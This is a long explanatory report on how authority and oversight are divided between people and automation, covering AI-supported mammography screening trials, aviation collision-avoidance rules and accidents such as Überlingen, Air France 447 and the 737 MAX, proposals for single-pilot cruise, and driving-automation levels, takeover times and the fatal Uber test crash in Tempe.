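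Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This meets the trial's standard of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

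This result strongly supports sorting, since the programme saved almost half the reading work with no measurable loss. But it comes from a single trial, MASAI, which was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported when its final results appeared, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The German PRAIM study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 sites. The study's software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had reached a judgment. If the radiologist saw nothing wrong, the software raised an alert and marked the suspicious area. In these cases the machine checks the person's work, much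 as Fitts and his co-authors recommended.

Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same number of women for further tests. The software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this statistically, which is less reliable than random assignment. More than half of the additional cancers were early and non-invasive, and may never become dangerous. The researchers have not yet reported interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

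PRAIM also provides real numbers for weighing the benefits of this kind of review against its harms. In the group with AI, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists nevertheless recalled 1,905 of these women and found cancer in 20. The other 1,885 had a false alarm, which is about 94 for each cancer found. At the measured average of 39 seconds per examination, a single reading of them all takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. By a simple count of right and wrong answers, the review did far more harm than good. It was worthwhile if missing a cancer is worse than 94 false alarms plus 84 hours of reading. The share of the software's misses that the radiologists caught, *d*, is still unknown because nobody knows how many cancers both missed.

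Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Compared with screening without AI, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher instead of 17.6% higher, recalls 15% lower, and the reading work 57% lower. No programme in the study worked this way, so the calculation is a good reason to run a trial of deferral but cannot replace one.

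MASAI and PRAIM compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't. Neither study had a group in which software decided every case, so they cannot show that the combination beats the machine alone.

### What the trials leave out

Even a large trial provides little evidence about rare failures. About 53,000 women in MASAI had screening with AI, so a fault that affects one examination in 100,000 would probably not have occurred among them. Failures may also come in clusters, for example if an update to one clinic's X-ray machines made the software tag every image as normal. A person whose role is to notice such a failure contributes nothing to the trial's results unless one happens during it.

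The mix of cases can also change after the trial. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers tested Google's mammography software on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without affecting patients' care. The new cases differed enough that the software's threshold needed resetting. Deferral is especially vulnerable to such changes because a machine that is wrongly confident about unfamiliar cases will not pass them to a person.

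Deferral also changes the mix of cases people see. A caseworker who receives only the 20 hardest claims each day no longer sees ordinary ones for comparison, so accuracy measured on all 400 claims may not last. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

The formula also leaves out aims such as dignity and accountability, which can be good reasons to keep a reviewer even if the reviewer makes decisions slightly less accurate. An office that keeps a reviewer for these reasons should know how many additional wrong decisions result, which in the first example is eight or nine in every 1,000.

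## How aviation has settled who has final authority

When two airliners are on a collision course, their crews have less than a minute to act and can't correct a mistake weeks later, as a benefits office can when it wrongly refuses a claim. Someone therefore has to decide in advance whose instruction the crews must follow. Aviation has written such rules for decades, often after an accident showed that one was missing or unclear.

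### Two instructions over Lake Constance

Most airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS (international rules use the name ACAS). It works without ground equipment by sending signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first issues a traffic alert. At cruising height, it issues a resolution advisory about 35 seconds before the predicted closest approach. This is a spoken and displayed instruction to climb or descend, and the pilots still have to fly the manoeuvre. When both aircraft have the system, the two computers coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

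On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, on the German shore of Lake Constance. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the collision. A controller in Zurich was handling the airspace alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his company had tolerated for years. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system and put the radar into a reduced mode, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own screens and tried to call Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

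| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS issues a traffic alert in both cockpits |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
| 33 | A copilot in the Tupolev points out the instruction to climb; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
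| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The controller had seen the Tupolev respond and apparently thought the danger was over, so he turned to a late arrival at another airport. TCAS did not transmit its advisories to the ground, and the controller's radar could not have shown him the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision.

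Either instruction would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same source. The Tupolev descended about 1,100 feet before the impact, so it would have passed roughly that far below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected. TCAS could reverse its advice when a crew did the opposite, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two never met that condition because they descended at almost the same rate.

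### The rule that came afterwards

The existing rules did not make clear whether the crews should follow TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets common aviation standards, described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. It warned against flying opposite to an advisory, but in an annex that consists mainly of technical specifications. The Tupolev's manual was inconsistent. One passage described keeping a lookout and obeying controllers as the most important protection against collisions, while another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS advisory.

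ICAO (2002) pointed out in a letter to governments after the collision that it had already stated in its 1997 training objectives that a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow the advisory. But those objectives were in an attachment to a letter about training. FlightGlobal judged that both crews had followed their own countries' procedures without departing from ICAO's standards. The BFU nevertheless listed the Tupolev's descent against the advisory and the controller's late instruction as immediate causes, and the contradictory rules as a systemic cause.

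ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). Under the new text, in ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Aircraft Operations* (2003), pilots are to follow an advisory from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They are not to manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over TCAS.

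The amendment kept the sentence about the pilot's best judgement and full authority, so the pilot still has final authority. But a rule now governs how to use it in one situation where there is no time to weigh the options. The BFU wanted such a rule because, in its words, a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". TCAS recalculates every second and coordinates both aircraft, while the controller works from older information and may have made the mistake that brought the aircraft close together.

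Responsibility moves with authority. Once a crew leaves its clearance to follow an advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging the crew's report that it is back on its clearance or returning to it. ICAO had this rule before 2002, but controllers can apply it only if they know about the advisory.

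### How often pilots comply

Crews have not reliably followed the clearer rule. In *What's going on up there?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of advisories as followed and 58% as either ignored or flown in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of controllers and pilots, gives the share flown in the opposite direction as 34%.

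Slow responses account for part of this. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar data to measure compliance eight and twelve seconds after an advisory. ICAO's training guidance allows pilots five seconds to react and expects an acceleration of about a quarter of g, so a pilot who used all five seconds would only just reach the usual 1,500 feet per minute at eight seconds. The Boeing crew at Überlingen obeyed TCAS and took about twelve seconds to reach that rate. In the study, compliance was markedly better at twelve seconds than at eight, but crews were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

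For instructions to climb or descend, FlightGlobal reports, opposite reactions reached 22%, and compliance never exceeded 30% however long the advisory lasted. Slowness doesn't explain why a crew would go the wrong way. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the study did not examine the reasons. Some crews may have seen another aircraft and decided that they were safe. ICAO warns about this because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

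The simulator study *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) found full compliance in 68% of runs. Training improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. Flying the advisory automatically increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews fly the manoeuvre. IATA, the airlines' association, planned to add compliance measures to its safety dashboard in 2025 so that airlines could monitor their own crews.

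### Limits that a pilot can and cannot push past

A pilot can disregard TCAS, but some flight controls block the pilot's commands. On modern Airbus aircraft, computers pass the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces and, in normal operation, keep the aircraft within an "envelope" of safe flight. They limit the bank to 67 degrees, the load to 2.5 g, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) to less than the angle at which the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Computers on Boeing's 777 and 787 also resist such manoeuvres, but a pilot can exceed the limits by pulling or turning harder.

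With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall. The argument for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so pilots may need to exceed the limits. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell some 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out at about 5 g, twice the Airbus limit. The aircraft was damaged but landed. However, it had no such protections, and they might have stopped the fall much earlier.

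Hard limits also depend on correct data. In 2008, false angle-of-attack readings led the computers of a Qantas A330 to push its nose down in level cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The case shows that a machine with authority over the pilot needs better protection against bad sensors than one that only advises. It is hard to tell from accident rates which approach is safer, because the two manufacturers' aircraft differ in many other ways.

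### A sudden handover

When the computers detect that their data are unreliable, they return more control to the pilots, which can be just as dangerous. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an A330, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

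The aircraft was still flying normally, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. But the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped because the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it came back when the copilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

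France's accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never identified the stall. Neither copilot had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. Bainbridge had described this problem, in which people must take over a difficult task they have had little chance to practise. The pilots also lost a protection they were used to when they took over, and only a small change on their displays indicated the loss.

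### A machine that acted on one sensor

The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had the opposite problem, because the automation kept overriding them. Boeing had added a function called MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. It moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, and it relied on only one of the two angle-of-attack sensors. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

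On 29 October 2018, a wrongly calibrated sensor on Lion Air flight 610 indicated that the nose was much too high, so the MCAS software pushed it down. The captain could stop each movement with a switch on the control column, but MCAS started again five seconds after he released the switch. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who soon lost control. All 189 people on board died.

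Pilots did have an override, a pair of switches that cut electrical power to the tail's trim motor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and use the switches quickly. But the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the unwanted movement without the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA, the US regulator, reminded crews of the switches that cut power to the electric trim. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died. Both crews had formal authority over the aircraft, but the Lion Air crew lacked the knowledge to use it and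 the Ethiopian crew could not physically carry out the procedure.

Regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. In the redesigned version, MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once for each event, and cannot push harder than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again.

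### Manual flying skill

These accidents raised the question of how well airline pilots can still fly by hand. In September 2013, a working group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and pilots reported to the FAA on flight-path automation. It had reviewed 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports, and observers' records from more than 9,000 flights. The Associated Press, which saw a draft in 2011, reported that pilots had trouble flying manually or made mistakes with the automated controls in more than 60% of the accidents and 30% of the major incidents.

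A sample of accidents shows how flights go wrong but leaves out most of the flights that automation or a pilot saved. The working group recognised this and found that pilots frequently deal with risks before they become serious, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' manual flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map and recognising a failed instrument. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but the results suggest that a few hand-flown landings each month would maintain only some of these skills.

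In January 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often when conditions allowed. That November it required airlines to train crews in simulators to recover from full stalls and other upsets, and gave them until 2019 to comply. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of practice.

### One pilot awake

In the European Union, commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats must have two pilots, and so must jets. Manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot sleep away from the controls during cruise. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examined for EASA whether this could be as safe as the current arrangement.

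Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, but they must then take 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The new proposal is for segments of 120 to 150 minutes. The researchers combined earlier literature, interviews and a large survey with two simulator studies. They used an A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and an A350 simulator to study how a lone pilot copes with normal flight and with failures.

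In the A320 study, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot segment, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted segment as they did otherwise, but this offers limited reassurance because the study had few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair a person for up to 35 minutes after waking. Many pilots in the A350 study thought it unrealistic to wait out a fixed recovery period in an emergency, especially if the person waking up was the captain.

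During a simulated medical emergency, a lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was corrected only when the other pilot came back. One mistake isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but almost all the participants were concerned about losing the cross-check a second pilot provides. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who can question a decision.

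A colleague also notices when a pilot falls ill. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, detection took 90 seconds on average, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues use that average as the standard for a monitoring system and conclude that no available equipment matches a human colleague. Cameras and eye trackers miss some signs, such as illogical remarks, and pilots are unlikely to accept more intrusive sensors. A cabin attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that would be much too slow for a sudden collapse, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

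Some obstacles are more mundane. The lone pilot would have to stay strapped in for the whole segment, but healthy pilots average only a little over two hours between toilet visits. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask, possibly within 15 seconds.

Rutten and colleagues conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They did not show that smaller crews are unsafe, partly because manufacturers did not give them details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. EASA accepted the conclusion for current cockpits and will now concentrate on putting new monitoring and workload-reducing technology into aircraft with two pilots. Any later move to smaller crews would depend on data from those flights. This order makes sense because a monitoring system that fails to detect a sick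 pilot does less harm when a second pilot is present.

### The dispute over the second pilot

The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated in cruise, and that better systems, new procedures and help from the ground could make up for an absent pilot. They can also point out that one pilot is already in control alone for short periods. They want to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, which now carry three or four so that the pilots can take turns resting. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus and Cathay Pacific were working on such an arrangement for the A350.

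Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, answer that two rested pilots at the controls are a basic safeguard and that the motive for removing one is commercial. The unions have an interest in pilots' jobs, just as manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that cost less to run, so comparing motives does little to settle the dispute. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US accident data from 1980 to 1989 that bear on the two-pilot rule. In scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. In charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations.

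That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a lone pilot who felt faint and landed safely might never appear in accident data. Pilots can also be impaired without collapsing. The same report gives a rate of 0.45 medical incapacitations per ten million flight hours, while pilots in the survey recalled noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand hours. The second figure depends on memory and seems to include severe tiredness. Even if it is a hundred times too high, a monitoring system would have to detect far more drowsy or confused pilots than unconscious ones, and current sensors are worst at detecting drowsiness and confusion.

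The savings are also less certain than the argument implies. The Rutten, Zon and Roelen study projected no economic benefit unless regulators extended the hours that two pilots may work. But longer hours would add to the fatigue that the simulator crews reported, so a fair test of the proposal would have to include them.

Small aircraft show that the two-pilot rule is partly a judgment about how much risk to accept. Europe has certified some light jets, such as the Cessna Citation 525, for a single pilot if they carry specified equipment. Requirements are stricter for airliners partly because many more people would die in a crash.

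### EASA's levels for AI

EASA has begun to classify AI systems by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with one. At Level 3, advanced automation, the person may be at a remote location or absent. In November 2025 the agency published its first proposed rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. In June 2026 it proposed a third edition of its guidance, which would extend the framework to Level 3 and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026).

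The levels help a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but they don't determine whose instruction takes precedence in a disagreement. TCAS contains no machine learning, but it would resemble a Level 1 system because it only advises the pilot, and its advice overrides a controller's instruction. An AI system that suggested routes to pilots could be at the same level and have no precedence over anyone. Each new system will need its own rule about conflicts, as TCAS did.

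### What aviation's rules depend on

Aviation can leave hard decisions to operators partly because it selects, examines and keeps training them. The form of the training matters. Both crews at Überlingen had passed courses on TCAS, but only the Boeing pilots had practised with it in a simulator. The Tupolev's airline said its pilots had never encountered a TCAS event in flight. A firm that gives staff an hour's introduction to a new AI tool should not expect them to override it well under pressure.

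Crews can learn from other crews' narrow escapes if reports reach them in time. In the United States, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. In January 2001, two airliners nearly collided over Japan after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS. The investigation report is dated 12 July 2002, eleven days after the Überlingen collision, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003). *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) adds that Swiss air traffic organisations had missed chances to learn from two earlier near-collisions. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft by using the cut-off switches, but did not mention the switches in the maintenance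 log.

The time available determines what kind of authority is useful. The crew of flight 447 had about four minutes, much longer than a driver usually gets to take back control of a partly automated car, and still did not work out what was happening. At Überlingen the crews had 36 seconds after the advisories. In that time a pilot can carry out an instruction but can hardly investigate which of two is better, so pilots need a rule, set beforehand, for which one to follow.

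Shared rules matter most when several people act at once. If one airline tells its pilots to obey TCAS and another tells its pilots to obey the controller, their aircraft can descend into each other, even though each policy may look sensible on its own. ICAO could address this because nearly every country belongs to it and its procedures reach airlines through national regulators and operating manuals. Few other industries adopting AI have a body with comparable reach.

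## How driving automation has divided the task between driver and car

Road traffic has no equivalent of ICAO's rule on TCAS advisories. Most drivers pass one test when they are young, and nobody retrains them when they buy a car with new automation. For years, manufacturers largely decided for themselves how car and driver would share the work, though the industry does have a common vocabulary for describing how it is shared.

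### Who steers, who watches and who responds

In 2014 the engineering body SAE International introduced six levels of driving automation. PAVE (2026), a public education campaign, describes them as the industry's standard language. Each level is defined by the answers to three questions.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed? | Who watches the road? | Who must respond if the automation can't cope? |
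|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Car does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Car, in set conditions | Car | Driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Car, in set conditions | Car | Car |
| 5 | Car, everywhere | Car | Car |

The set conditions are the roads, speeds and weather that the designer planned for, such as a motorway in dry daylight. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count towards any level because it helps only briefly and the driver must then resume full control, as Mueller explains in *Advanced driver assistance*. The levels describe the roles of the driver and the car, not how well the car drives. A Level 2 car may go for an hour without a mistake, but it stays at Level 2 because its driver is supposed to be watching.

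The car steers, accelerates and brakes at both Level 2 and Level 3, but the driver's job is different. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a leaflet from the US road safety regulator, sums up Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request.

Level 3 is the only level of driving automation whose rules let a person lose track of the road and still rely on that person to take over when needed. A Level 3 driver may read email for twenty minutes and then have only seconds to work out where the other cars are. Supervising a Level 2 car is dull, but the driver at least sees the traffic develop. At Level 4, nobody has to take over.

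*Level 3 Automated Driving*, published by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the US carmakers' association, notes that after a mechanical failure the driver may have to take over without a takeover request. Few people drive Level 3 cars so far. Mercedes-Benz was the first company to offer Level 3 to American consumers, in the 2024 model year, and most carmakers now sell Level 2. But many Level 2 drivers treat their cars as if they were Level 3, and regular users often have a false sense of security about what the technology can do, according to research that Mueller cites.

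### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways, normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. At the maximum speed the regulation allows, 130 km/h, the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car. Take-over time ran from the car's request to take over, or from the event that made it necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds. Averages for the 520 experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, so those drivers had little reason to hurry.

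Drivers generally took longer to take over when they had more time to do so. Within studies, a generous time limit added 1.35 seconds compared with a tight one. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds, while looking at something hands-free added only 0.29, which suggests that much of the delay comes from putting the device down and moving the arms. Participants were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment, an advantage that a driver doesn't have when responding to the first takeover request in six months.

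Suppose a lorry has broken down 361 metres ahead, and the car signals the driver to take over. If the driver needs 2.72 seconds to respond, the car travels 98 metres in that time. Hard braking at 0.8 g takes another 83 metres, so the car stops about halfway to the lorry. A driver who needs eight seconds has 72 metres left to brake and hits the lorry. Anyone who needs more than about 7.7 seconds can't stop in time.

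The mean response time is a poor guide to how much warning drivers need. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers can be much slower than the averages and that collisions come from these outliers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the rest used simulators, where responding slowly carries no risk of injury.

The car must also identify the problem ten seconds ahead. The long-range radar on the test car Uber was using in 2018 reached 180 metres, which a car at 130 km/h covers in five seconds. Newer sensors have a longer range, but they cannot detect objects around bends or over hills. Ten seconds' warning is realistic for a motorway exit or the end of the mapped road. The car itself must handle a sudden hazard, such as a mattress falling off a trailer, even when a driver is available to take over.

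Drivers need time to regain full control after they touch the wheel or the brake. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. At 130 km/h, a car travels well over a kilometre in that time. Watching the road may not be enough either, just as having the instruments in front of them was not enough for the crew of flight 447. In a 2018 test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit a dummy obstacle in their lane after supervising a very reliable system. They were looking at the obstacle, but many expected the car to avoid it.

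### Checking that the driver is paying attention

Since Level 2 depends on the driver's supervision, manufacturers have cars check whether the driver is paying attention. The older method uses a sensor in the steering column to measure torque, the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, so a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading messages. Drivers can also fool it by hanging a weight on the wheel. An attentive driver with a light grip may get repeated, unnecessary warnings.

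A camera that tracks the driver's head and eyes comes closer to measuring attention. Ford uses one in BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. In early 2024, two Fords using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

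In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board examined what the cameras monitoring the drivers had missed. In San Antonio, the driver kept looking at the car's central screen. Each brief glance at the road reset the warning timer, so a driver could look away for most of a minute without triggering the warning. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone. The system could not distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held up in line with the road.

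Better software could fix the first fault by adding up glances over a longer period. The second is harder to fix because a camera cannot detect whether a driver staring straight ahead is thinking about the traffic.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, began rating these safeguards in 2024. Of the first 14 systems, one earned "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). For a "good" rating, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, escalate through several kinds of alert, involve the driver in lane changes, and switch off its automated features if the driver unfastens the seat belt. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Ford's BlueCruise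 and Tesla's Autopilot among the systems rated "poor". The ratings are based on design and don't show how many crashes a better design would prevent.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

The evidence that Level 2 automation makes driving safer overall is weak, so a carmaker would struggle to use it to argue that imperfect supervision matters little. IIHS (2024) compared crash records of Nissan and BMW models with and without Level 2 systems. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist at first appeared to reduce crashes. Cars with it had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars with no crash avoidance features, compared with 49% fewer for cars with only collision warning and automatic braking.

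But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little use for the system and its lane centering often doesn't work. The apparent benefit was also greatest in the dark. Cars with ProPILOT were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explain part of the difference. For BMW, the researchers found no significant effect on the lane departure crashes they could study.

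These cars date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The records also don't show whether the automation was on at the time of a crash. A small benefit could therefore have gone unnoticed, but a large one should have shown up on motorways, where people use these systems most.

Automatic emergency braking has a much better record. Combined with forward collision warning, it halves rear-end crashes, according to a study that Mueller cites. The machine checks the driver, as Fitts and his co-authors advised, while Level 2 automation reverses these roles.

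### A death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
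|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | "Other" again, now partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle", fully in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
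| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel; the car is travelling at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

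Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car gave Vasquez no signal when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, and by then it was too late to prevent it. Uber was relying on the safety driver to handle such emergencies.

Vasquez had put her phone at the bottom of the center console, where it streamed a television show throughout the drive. She was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

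Uber had made this failure more likely. Five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely looked at the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and people watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

The company had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed perfect sensors, but in an independent track test the standard car likewise either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed sharply before hitting it.

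### The nearest human

Fortune (2019) reported that in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and advised the police to look further into Vasquez, the backup driver. Prosecutors later charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

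In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility can fall on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone "protects the integrity of the technological system" and leaves the nearest operator to bear the responsibility.

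The Tempe crash fits the idea only in part. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, training and enough time, and her employer's rules prohibited phone use. At any moment she had more control than the Lion Air pilots, who did not know what was pushing their aircraft's nose down. But Uber had asked her to stay alert alone, night after night, for a failure that almost never came. She could do this for a minute, but it is doubtful that most people could do it for a whole shift.

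The NTSB nevertheless named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to this ranking because the NTSB's report also treats loss of vigilance as a predictable result of the work. The objection is sound as far as prevention goes, since replacing Vasquez with another lone driver would have left the danger in place. Uber reduced the danger after the crash by going back to two people per car, monitoring their attention in real time and keeping Volvo's emergency braking on.

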